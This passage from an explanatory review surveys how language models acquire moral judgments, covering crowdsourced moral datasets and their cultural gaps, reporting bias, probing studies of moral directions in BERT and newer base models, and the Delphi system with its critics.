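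Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this criticism well. People support different moral theories, so building a test around just one would be arbitrary, but almost everyone agrees that you shouldn't push an elderly man in a wheelchair to the ground. A system that gets such cases wrong is not ready for harder ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call their dataset "just a first step". Lourie and colleagues add the practical reason that a system working among people has to anticipate their objections, whichever theory turns out to be right.

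There is a convincing case for using shared judgments to catch gross failures, but a much weaker one for treating a high score as moral competence. Filtering for agreement tends to remove scenarios in which two serious considerations conflict, which are the ones where a judge most needs to notice every relevant fact. A model could pass the whole test and still fail when keeping a promise to one friend means letting down another.

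### Who is missing

Clausen and colleagues reviewed studies of models as well as datasets. English appears in 60 of these studies, Chinese in 12, Hindi and Spanish in 6 each, and Arabic, German, Swahili and Russian in 4 each. Some of these smaller counts include the same translated data twice.

Nobody can give similar figures for age. Hendrycks and colleagues published no demographic information about the crowdworkers behind ETHICS, and Clausen and colleagues describe such information for Social Chemistry as limited. Scruples depends on whoever was commenting on one Reddit forum between November 2018 and April 2019. Older people are probably scarce in all three datasets, judging by what researchers know about Reddit users and crowdworkers in general.

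Forbes and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample and claim to describe only the English-speaking cultures of North America. They note that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is ordinary in some countries and presumptuous in others. They also point out that the identities of the people in a situation can change its moral significance. Calling the police on a neighbor may be worse if the neighbor is African American, because of racial profiling, but a one-line title will often omit such details.

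In a small check on ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked English-speaking crowdworkers in India to relabel the short commonsense scenarios, ten people to each, and found that the majority matched the original label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms rather than different values. But the scenarios had already been filtered for agreement, and the original writers had avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. Relabeling American scenarios also can't show whether Indian writers would have chosen different situations, for example, more about duties to in-laws or household staff.

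Building a dataset locally helps with this, though it can bring in other influences. CMoralEval uses scenarios written for a Chinese context and bases its account of morality partly on Confucianism and partly on the Communist Party's concept of civic morality. Clausen and colleagues stress that even a perfectly representative sample would not make the labels morally correct.

### Forum dilemmas and ordinary days

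Lourie and colleagues chose a forum partly because they expected it to be closer to real life than books are. The actions in Scruples do resemble most people's moral problems more than dilemmas about runaway driverless cars do. When the researchers sorted the actions by topic, the most frequent words included "friend", "girlfriend", "family", "parents" and "dog", and some of the actions involved shops and workplaces.

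But people post on such a forum only when they have doubts or when somebody has criticized them. The man who closed the door on the salesperson wrote about it because his friend had called him rude. The forum therefore has few acts that everyone approved of, few that nobody noticed, and probably few so bad that the person responsible would never ask strangers about them.

The 30,000 sentences that Forbes and colleagues took from a collection of crowdsourced stories are more ordinary. In one, a woman puts on slippers to protect her feet from a child's toys. In another, a husband surprises his wife with plane tickets. Even these are events that someone thought would make a story. Researchers could find out what people encounter day to day by using experience sampling, which prompts people at random moments to report what they have just done or seen. None of the four datasets includes material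 collected this way.

This problem is known as reporting bias. People write about what is unusual and leave out what is obvious, so an event can be much more or less common in text than in life. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme on this bias to argue against relying on books, but the bias also applies to forums.

Text can overrepresent broken promises because people rarely write about the ones that are kept. Suppose people make 1,000 promises to pick up a friend from the airport and keep 980 of them. If 10 of the 20 broken promises are written about, but only about 5 of the 980 kept ones, then two-thirds of the promises in the text are broken, compared with 2% in life.

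How much this matters depends on what the learner needs to know. A description of a broken promise usually comes with anger, an apology or an excuse, so text like this is a good source for the norm that people should keep promises but a poor source for how often they do. That frequency also affects moral judgments. A friend who is 20 minutes late deserves much more benefit of the doubt if most friends turn up in the end than if most don't.

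Rules of thumb are a partial remedy, because Forbes and colleagues asked people directly for norms that they would normally leave unstated. But each rule had to start from a situation that somebody had found worth writing down. People don't post about walking past a sleeping stranger without taking his shoes, so nobody is prompted to write the rule that you shouldn't take them.

An audit can show that a dataset over-represents broken promises, but not what a model will learn from them. A model might learn that people usually break promises, or it might learn from the anger in the same descriptions that broken promises are unexpected. Emelin and colleagues could see by reading their stories that good acts had happy endings, but they had to train a classifier to find out how much the pattern would help it.

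## What language models absorb from ordinary text

Some researchers examine the model itself instead of its training text. They choose models that, unlike Delphi, have had no training on moral labels, and look for moral distinctions in the numbers a model computes when it processes a sentence. Any distinction they find should come from ordinary text, unless the researchers introduced it through their choice of sentences.

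### The Moral Choice Machine

An early attempt used a sentence encoder, a program that converts a sentence into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. If we treat two embeddings as arrows from the same point, the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

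*The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020) scores an act by putting it into a question, such as "Should I kill people?", and comparing the question's embedding with those of two answers, "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The score is the cosine similarity to the "yes" answer minus the cosine similarity to the "no" answer, so a negative score marks the act as something not to do. With made-up similarities of 0.60 for "yes" and 0.68 for "no", killing people would score −0.08. The paper averages the score over ten question templates, because "Is it okay to" and "Is it recommended to" can get different answers for the same act.

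The scores depend on more than the verb. Killing time got a positive score and killing people a negative one, and the scores also distinguished eating from eating dirt, and spreading information from spreading misinformation.

For single verbs, the researchers compared the scores with each verb's association with lists of positive and negative words in a separate model trained on news. The two measures correlated strongly, but this is weak evidence that the scores reflect moral judgments. "Love" appears near pleasant words in almost any text and "kill" near unpleasant ones, so a score that tracked only pleasantness would also correlate strongly with these associations.

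The researchers also retrained the encoder on other material, including books from different centuries, three decades of news, religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. The scores changed with the text because the encoder had learned about right and wrong from the particular people who wrote its training data.

### A moral direction

*BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) had meanwhile tried the approach with BERT, a language model trained to predict words blanked out of a text. The paper argued that a better representation of language also gives a better representation of the moral values in it. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021) dropped the yes and no answers and looked for a single direction in BERT's embeddings that runs from bad acts to good ones.

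They started with a set of verbs that earlier work had rated as positive, neutral or negative, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal". They put each verb into several question templates and averaged the resulting embeddings. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the line along which the verbs were most spread out. If **m** is an arrow of length 1 along that line, the score of a new phrase with embedding **u** is its projection on the line:

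score = **u** · **m**

To calculate this, you multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results. The researchers then divided every score by the largest absolute score, which was for killing people, so that scores run from −1 to 1.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Here is the calculation with two, all of them made up:

| Question | Embedding | Score | Score divided by 10 |
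|---|---|---|---|
| Should I kill? | (−11, −2) | −10 | −1.0 |
| Should I steal? | (−1, −7) | −5 | −0.5 |
| Should I help? | (7, −1) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Should I love? | (5, 10) | 10 | 1.0 |

The four points are most spread out along the direction (0.8, 0.6), so the score for stealing is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−7) = −5. The question "Should I kill time?" played no part in finding the direction. If its embedding is (2, 4), its score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 4, or 0.4 after the division, which puts it on the good side even though it contains the word "kill".

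In this example, the main direction accounts for 71% of the variation among the verbs. It accounted for only 12.11% in the older encoder and 25.64% in BERT. When Schramowski and colleagues started from random verbs, BERT's share fell to 14.73% on average, and the scores correlated at best moderately with people's answers. So the arrangement of good and bad acts was already in BERT's embeddings, but the researchers had to choose verbs that differed morally to find it.

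The researchers compared the scores with the answers of 29 students and 234 crowdworkers, who said yes or no to questions such as "Should I steal money?". The correlation was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the crowdworkers, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. They also used the direction to pick the more acceptable sentence in each of 966 pairs from the ETHICS dataset, such as a pair about shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. This method was correct 84% of the time without any training on the dataset, while guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the two sentences in a pair often differ by only a few words.

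### Moral foundations in newer models

BERT is small by current standards. Two studies from 2026 examine larger models, and both include base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants. Even base models are imperfect evidence of what models learn from ordinary text, since web text probably includes psychology papers and the questionnaires researchers use as tests.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with the assistant version of each. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the numbers that represent the text. For each of five moral foundations, such as care, the researchers averaged these numbers at every layer over about 200 short scenarios on that foundation, then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios.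 The result was a direction for each foundation at each layer.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. They measured how far the scores of the relevant posts were from those of a baseline about mere social norms, in units of the spread within each group. The two groups were separable at the best layer in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, by 0.16 to 0.71 units. Overall, authority was encoded most strongly and loyalty most weakly.

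These separations are modest. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.71 means that a random post about the foundation outscores a random baseline item about 69% of the time. A separation of 0.16 means it does so about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. There is good evidence that base models encode these distinctions, but a single post's score would be a poor guide to its content.

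Later training changed the directions but did not create them. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and reduced the separation for every foundation in the smallest Qwen model. Moral text should score above the baseline, but it scored below it at a third of the layers in the base version of the Llama model and at only 4% of the layers in the assistant version.

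Yu and colleagues also broke the directions down into narrower features. Some are convincing, such as the separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress within care in one Llama model. Others are harder to accept as moral. One feature assigned to authority responds to polite expert advice, such as a passage about dealing with clutter, and another responds to job titles such as "assistant professor". An authority direction that includes such features may partly represent an official tone.

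### Six overlapping directions

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asks how the moral foundations relate to one another inside a model. Probes for care and loyalty would find the same direction if the model only detected that a text was about morality, and directions at right angles if it stored each foundation separately.

The study uses three base models from the research institute Ai2: OLMo-2 in two sizes, and OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its components. Another language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each of six foundations (the usual five and liberty). Each pair has a moral sentence and a neutral one matched for length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight.

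Every probe reached 100% accuracy at its best layer in the smaller OLMo-2, but with only 16 test sentences, the true accuracy could be as low as 79%. These results look far stronger than the separations Yu and colleagues found, probably partly because the material differs. A sentence written to illustrate disloyalty, paired with a neutral version, is much easier to classify than a Reddit post.

The six moral directions have something in common but are largely distinct. The average cosine between them was 0.26 at a representative layer, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. Reblitz-Richardson built six probes in the same way for non-moral properties such as tense, topic and grammaticality, and the average cosine between those was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle.

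That shared part could be emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal, cruelty and desecration are all upsetting. Comparing moral sentences with ones that are emotional but not moral would settle the question, but Reblitz-Richardson did not do this. Using a program that rates the sentiment of words, Yu and colleagues found that their moral scenarios were not generally more negative than the baseline, and that the loyalty scenarios were more positive. This offers some reassurance about their scenarios, but such a program can easily miss the emotional force of a plainly worded sentence.

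Reblitz-Richardson could also follow the directions as they formed, because Ai2 publishes copies of the smaller model saved during training:

| Training step | Average probe accuracy | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.18 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 0.34 |
| 36,000 | 96–98% | 0.29 |

At step 0, before the model had processed any text, the probes performed at chance. This is the clearest sign that the distinctions come from pretraining, since a probe that could learn them from 32 pairs alone would also have succeeded at step 0.

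Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of these groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places in different groups. This result is weak evidence against the theory, because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, and even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten.

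Reblitz-Richardson attributes the pairing of care and sanctity to regularities in how words and topics occur together in the training text. Writing about care and writing about sanctity both involve protecting something vulnerable, and two different model designs trained on similar text produced the same pairing. The inference is plausible, but all three models come from one family. A stronger test would train the same design on substantially different text and check whether the pairing changed.

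Two other results suggest caution in interpreting these directions. Reblitz-Richardson grouped the moral sentences by the model's internal activity, without using the labels, and the groups had almost nothing to do with the foundations. So although a probe can find the foundations, the model's activity isn't organized around them. Reblitz-Richardson also derived the directions again from 30 scenarios written by psychologists. The new directions matched the first set only weakly, with cosines between 0.07 for authority and 0.21 for liberty. The small number of scenarios may explain this, but two measurements of the same concept should agree much better.

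The study also fits probes to dilemmas, such as one in which a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. On average, the two foundations in conflict accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, against about 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remainder represents moral conflict itself, but much of it may reflect writing style, because the dilemmas read like stories while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements. The study's own analysis finds that this difference in style explains why the two kinds of direction cluster apart.

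### Correlation and agreement with people

Researchers can also ask a model to rate acts and compare its ratings with people's. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a near-perfect correlation between the two. In 2025, Grizzard and colleagues showed that ratings can correlate that highly and still agree poorly. This is possible because a correlation measures only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

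Suppose that people rate four minor offenses 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a ten-point scale of wrongness, and a model rates them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is exactly 1, because the model's rating rises by two points for every one-point rise in people's. Yet the model is 4.5 points too harsh on average, and it gives the highest rating to an act that people consider fairly mild. An assistant that warned about anything rated above 5 would warn about three of the four acts if it used the model's ratings, and about none if it used people's.

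A high correlation can even hide mistakes about which act is worse. Suppose people score two bad acts −0.9 and −0.7 and two good ones 0.7 and 0.9, and a model scores the same acts −0.7, −0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The model has the order wrong within both pairs, but the correlation is still 0.97 because the model separates the good acts from the bad ones and the list contains nothing in between.

The moral direction has both faults. Schramowski and colleagues print 26 example acts with BERT's scores and people's, and the average gap between BERT and the crowdworkers works out at about 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1. These are some of the acts:

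| Act | BERT | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Harming animals | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

BERT's scores are right about the worst acts, but they rank killing time above helping old people. Anyone who wants to use a model's ratings in place of people's should therefore check how large the errors are and how the model rates moderately serious acts, since a correlation across the whole list provides little information about those acts.

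### Norms of different countries

A model's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. In the table, the students and the crowdworkers differ by 0.7 on having a gun for self-defense and by 0.8 on eating meat, so a single score can't match both groups. Schramowski and colleagues note that BERT learned mostly from English books and Wikipedia, and may mainly reflect English-speaking cultures of this century.

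Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of Cultural Moral Norms in Large Language Models*, tested English-language models against two international surveys of moral attitudes, covering 55 and 40 countries. The models predicted norms across countries less accurately than models in earlier studies had predicted English-speaking norms. Further training on the survey answers improved predictions across countries but made predictions of English-speaking norms less accurate. The models they tested are now several generations old, and newer ones have processed far more text, though probably still much less about some countries than others.

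Yu and colleagues (2026) found that base models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families distinguished the same five moral foundations, although Qwen's developer is Chinese and the other two are Western. This is only indirect evidence about how moral values differ between cultures, because the scenarios and posts were in English. A model can distinguish loyalty from fairness in English sentences without carrying any information about how people in Chengdu would weigh the two. Yu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that English-heavy training text skews models toward the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and that this bias may persist in multilingual models.

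A model might lack information about a country's norms, or it might have the information and still judge by American norms unless the user names the country. A tester can tell these faults apart by asking the model to judge an act without mentioning a country, then asking what most people in Indonesia, for example, would think of it. More text about Indonesia would help with the first fault but not necessarily with the second.

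### Whether the model uses the information

BERT's moral direction doesn't always match the words BERT produces. Harming strangers got the lowest possible score on this direction, but when Schramowski and colleagues had BERT fill in the blank in "Harming strangers is a … behaviour", its top choices included "normal" and "natural". The score came from a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences, which may explain part of the mismatch. They also used BERT's direction to filter the output of another model, GPT-2. On prompts that tended to elicit toxic text, the filter reduced the probability of at least one toxic completion from 71% to 31%. The information in BERT was therefore good enough for a filter, but this result doesn't suggest that GPT-2 used its own moral information.

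To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to alter that direction, as they did with the board in the Othello experiment. Yu and colleagues added their directions to the models' internal activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved in proportion to the amount added. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide.

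It is less clear that the models rely on these directions when nobody interferes, because adding a strong signal for care may change an answer even if the model normally arrives at it some other way. The effects were also less consistent outside the original questionnaire. When the researchers pushed the models from authority toward care, answers to a different questionnaire about values moved as psychologists would predict in 76% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted. Removing a direction tests reliance more directly. Reblitz-Richardson tried this and found some effect, but treats the result as preliminary because there was no comparison with removing a random direction.

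Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, found that altering a model's internal activity can have opposite effects in different models. Their probes estimated which ethical theories a model's written reasoning drew on at each step, with 17% to 22% less error than an estimate based only on the step's position. The most informative layer was 63 of 81 in a Llama model and 17 of 81 in a Qwen model. When the researchers altered the activity during writing, the link between keeping to one theory and answering correctly grew stronger in Qwen and disappeared in Llama. It would take separate experiments to show whether such information affects what a model does, as opposed to what it writes about morality.

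Even information that a model does use may be purely descriptive. The studies of BERT, OLMo and the other models compare them with what people say or with categories from psychology. Judged by what people say, BERT's score for eating meat is an error, since the students were evenly split and about 90% of the crowdworkers answered yes. A vegetarian philosopher might argue that BERT's score is closer to the truth than either group's answers, and no correlation with human ratings could show that the philosopher is mistaken.

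## Training a model on labelled moral judgments

Probes can find moral information in a model trained without moral labels, but they don't show how much such labels would help. The most direct test is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. They put it online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports newer comparisons and a hybrid version with explicit moral rules.

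The design follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgments on particular cases and look for patterns in them. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for working from cases instead of principles. AI systems have trouble applying abstract principles, especially when they conflict. Collecting other people's judgments also leaves the researchers less room to impose their own values, though it doesn't remove their influence entirely.

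### Assembling the Norm Bank

The training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines material from four existing datasets:

| Source | Examples in the bank | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.5 million | Actions and judgments taken from rules of thumb |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral acts, with the situation and intention |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts, each rephrased as the act of saying or posting it |
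| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios from the commonsense part |

A fifth dataset, Scruples, supplied pairs of actions for a ranking task that the 2025 paper leaves out.

The bank's 1.7 million examples come from far fewer human judgments. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules of thumb, so each rule produced about five examples. Software could present an action alone, as a question or with its original situation attached. It also reversed rules, turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the correct answer "no, it is kind". Some examples differ only in punctuation, capital letters or word endings, which the researchers varied so that Delphi would tolerate untidy input.

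Delphi has two output formats. In the free-form format, it receives a situation and returns a class (good, discretionary or bad) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". In the yes/no format, it receives a statement such as "women cannot be scientists" and returns agreement or disagreement, also with a short phrase. About 1.2 million examples are free-form and 478,000 are yes/no.

Delphi began as T5, a language model with 11 billion weights that Google had pretrained. A team that included three of Delphi's builders trained T5 on commonsense questions to make UNICORN, and Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank to make Delphi. They chose UNICORN for its information about how the world works, which a model needs to judge, for example, whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

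### Delphi's scores

The main test used 1,000 randomly chosen examples that the researchers had kept out of training. Three crowdworkers rated each answer, and it counted as correct if at least two found it plausible. Delphi scored 92.8%, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on web text does not give a model a moral sense and that developers need to teach one explicitly.

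The comparisons in the 2025 paper weaken that conclusion. GPT-3 scored 82.8% when its prompt included examples of the task, which shrank the gap from about 33 points to 10. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, and a few examples can't teach much about morality. GPT-3 must already have had most of the information it needed, and the examples probably helped it produce the expected kind of answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples.

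Delphi also scored 86.9% on an automatic measure after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, fewer than 2,000 examples. Training on the full set raised the score to 93.2%, nearly halving the error rate. Much of Delphi's performance therefore probably came from its earlier training on ordinary text and commonsense questions.

Accuracy depended on the variety of the training examples as well as their number. One training set contained only simple actions, such as "speaking". Another was one-seventh the size but also included actions in context, such as "speaking loudly in a library", and it gave higher accuracy (89.7% against 87.1%). This is modest but direct evidence that a model learns more from varied descriptions than from a larger number of bare ones.

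Delphi, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are outdated, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. The experiment is still useful because the researchers knew exactly which moral labels they had added and could vary the number.

### Successes and failures

Delphi's answers to slightly altered situations are more informative than its average score. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) found some of the failures below by testing a later version of Delphi through its website. Jiang and colleagues reported the others.

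| What varies | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Killing a bear is okay to save a child but wrong to please a child | Gave the wrong verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" |
| Country | Greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France but rude in Vietnam | Called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive |
| Wording | "Hitting the hay" is good, but "hitting the wall" is bad | Rejected both the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong |
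| Manners | Throwing a metal ball is dangerous, but throwing a meatball is rude | Called it wrong to put ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad |

The tone of the words alone does not easily explain Delphi's different answers in the two bear cases. "Please" is a pleasant word, so a model that just added up the tone of the words should have been lenient in both. The genocide failure suggests that Delphi still had trouble with scale. It may have learned that a good purpose can excuse an act such as killing a bear, without learning how much a good purpose can excuse.

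### Human rights and explicit rules

To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, such as "poor people" or "women". This made 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any answer that disagreed as an error.

Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore reflect that many people are denied these rights in practice.

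Delphi could have achieved the low error rates on the human-rights test without much information about rights, because agreeing is the right answer to most of the statements. When Fraser and colleagues tested Delphi on statements from a moral questionnaire, it agreed with all of them, including reworded versions, and rejected almost all of the direct negations.

The first of the researchers' two remedies was to add training data. They selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three crowdworkers check Delphi's answer to each. Delphi+, a model also trained on this data, made errors on 0.7% of the rights statements, or 0.1% when the statements were worded with "should".

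The other remedy was a hybrid system that combines Delphi with rules, in line with Rawls's later view that principles and judgments on cases should correct each other. It works in four steps:

1. A language model paraphrases the situation, and software splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the whole situation, each paraphrase and each part. Separate rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles, such as "do not kill", supply further verdicts.
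3. Software marks the pairs of verdicts that conflict.
4. An optimizer chooses which verdicts to keep, and the majority of those decides the answer.

The optimizer maximizes this total:

total = weights of the verdicts kept + number of conflicting pairs in which it drops at least one verdict

Delphi's verdicts on the whole situation and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while verdicts on parts and verdicts from rules have a weight of 1. If Delphi labels an atrocity "neutral" but labels two paraphrases of it "bad", and two rules also give "bad", the neutral verdict conflicts with the other four. Keeping all five verdicts scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral one scores 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8, plus 4 for the resolved conflicts, for a total of 12. The optimizer drops the neutral verdict, so the answer is "bad".

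The hybrid improved accuracy by 3.7% on a set of morally charged queries that were difficult for Delphi, but accuracy fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The gain is small, but a user can trace an answer to particular rules and verdicts, much as with GenEth. The hybrid also shares one of GenEth's limits, because its rules depend on a list of morally significant words that the researchers compiled from development examples. A consideration that none of those words captures can't trigger a rule.

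### Predicting people and judging acts

Delphi attracted a lot of criticism, much of it about offensive outputs. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task. They point out that training rewards a model for giving high probability to the answers in its dataset, so even a perfect model would only reproduce what a particular group of people would have answered at a particular time.

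Averaging many people's answers doesn't solve this, according to Talat and colleagues. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate, because there is a true weight and individual errors tend to cancel out. But moral errors may be widely shared, so averaging wouldn't remove them. Discrimination against Roma people has majority support in some parts of Europe, so a model trained on answers from those places could reproduce it.

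An average can also hide disagreement. If 60% of people call an act okay and 40% call it wrong, a well-trained model might assign roughly those probabilities to the two answers, but Delphi displays only one. Talat and colleagues add that people revise their norms by arguing about them, and nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible for a verdict.

They also reject the claim that Delphi is purely descriptive. A survey would report that most respondents thought an act was wrong, while Delphi outputs "you shouldn't", which is an instruction. This criticism is convincing, especially for a public website that answers questions beginning with "should I". Naming the group whose judgments Delphi predicts would help, but the builders would then have to stop presenting its output as a moral judgment.

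In their reply, Jiang and colleagues say they release the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without endorsing those judgments. They accept that crowds share prejudices, which is why they built the hybrid, and say Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions. They respond to the view that morality is too personal to teach to machines by citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that found similarities between the moral systems of different societies. Those similarities support training a model on widely shared norms, such as the one against murder, but don't help with questions that divide a society.

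The two groups also disagree about what belongs in a moral dataset. Talat and colleagues object that the training data mix moral judgments with other kinds, and note that Delphi answers "it's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Jiang and colleagues include a wide range of social norms because some psychologists see no coherent boundary between morality and convention. This is a reasonable defense of including table manners, but not allergies, since drinking the milk breaks no social norm.

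Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, counted 16 uses of "diverse" in the original Delphi paper and found no evidence that the crowdworkers were diverse. Delphi's builders largely conceded this in their 2025 paper, which describes the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American.

### Delphi's moral profile

Fraser and colleagues tested which general principles Delphi had learned from individual cases. They adapted three psychological questionnaires to its input format and worded most statements in several ways, because a small change in wording could reverse an answer.

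Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to community or religion. Of the moral foundations, it scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. On a scale of utilitarian views, it agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare matters equally and with none that would allow harming someone for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues note that this profile resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels.

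The match is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. T5's pretraining text may lean the same way. The builders had also updated Delphi after the public found racist and sexist answers, so some of the profile may come from those updates. Delphi's answer to "aborting a baby" changed from "it's murder" in an early version to "it's acceptable" in the version that Fraser and colleagues tested, and each answer misrepresents the views of many Americans.

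Some of Delphi's verdicts on particular cases also did not fit the profile. People who care mainly about autonomy and harm tend to tolerate acts that are disgusting but hurt nobody, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi condemned all five such cases. It also approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, although it had rejected every questionnaire statement in favor of harming one person to help others.

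People are inconsistent too, and many of them approve of diverting the streetcar. But one person's inconsistency affects fewer decisions than that of a widely used model, which would repeat it for every user. Fraser and colleagues also doubt that predicting human judgments better would be enough to guide a machine. Even if we know that 70% of annotators approve of an act, we still have to decide what the machine should do.

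### When similar wording is a poor guide

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask what fine-tuned models rely on when they judge a new situation. Language models represent texts with similar wording and topics in similar ways. This works well for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, because reviewers reuse words such as "dull" and "delightful". But the moral point of a sentence often depends on what it implies. For example, the Social Chemistry situations "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" share hardly any words, but crowdworkers assigned both to the moral foundation of authority.

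In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained BERT to identify the moral foundation of a situation or a rule of thumb. Accuracy on the rules approached 100% for the training examples but stayed much lower for new ones. They then simplified the task to two categories and increased the training set from 1,000 examples to as many as 210,000. Accuracy on new film reviews kept improving, but accuracy on new Social Chemistry items did not.

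Liu and colleagues conclude that the models need close matches in their training data, but unreliable labels could produce the same pattern. A model can memorize an arbitrary label, which raises its training accuracy but doesn't help it label new items. Many people would label the birthday party example as care, and in Social Chemistry a single crowdworker often chose the label.

They also fine-tuned two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write a rule of thumb or a judgment for each situation. In one version, the model had to name the moral foundation before answering. On Social Chemistry, this raised Mistral's word overlap (on a scale from 0 to 1) with the crowdworkers' rules from 0.23 to 0.42, and with their judgments from 0.23 to 0.46. The improvement is large, although word overlap is a crude measure, since "it's fine" and "that's okay" have no words in common.

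To find out why naming the foundation helped, the researchers looked for the training examples that supported each new answer. They gave each training example this score:

score = similarity to the new situation × probability of the training example's own answer

The similarity is the cosine between the model's internal activity for the two situations. The researchers then checked whether, for the new situation, the model assigned higher probability to the answers of high-scoring examples than to those of low-scoring ones. It did so for 91% to almost 100% of the test items, depending on the model and task.

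They take this as evidence that the models generalize from similar examples. But the score also rises with the probability of the training example's answer. A common answer such as "it's wrong" may be probable for almost any situation, so the pattern could appear even if similarity had little effect.

When the models named the foundation first, the supporting examples were generally less similar to the new situation, which suggests that the models relied less on close matches. But in most of the comparisons, the supporting examples were no more likely to involve the same moral foundation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models still depended on surface meaning. This conclusion goes a little too far, because the models classified film reviews very well even though only about half of the supporting reviews had the right label. The study gives good reason to suspect that relying on similar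 wording limits moral learning, but it doesn't show that more varied training or a larger model couldn't overcome this.

### Held-out items and new situations

Delphi's main score mostly measures interpolation, which means handling new items that fall between familiar ones. The test examples were held out, meaning they were not used in training, but they came from the same bank as the training examples. About nine in ten examples in the bank derive from Social Chemistry, where crowdworkers wrote rules about a single line of text. Even if no rule appears in both training and testing, the test examples have the same topics, style and kind of annotator as the training examples.

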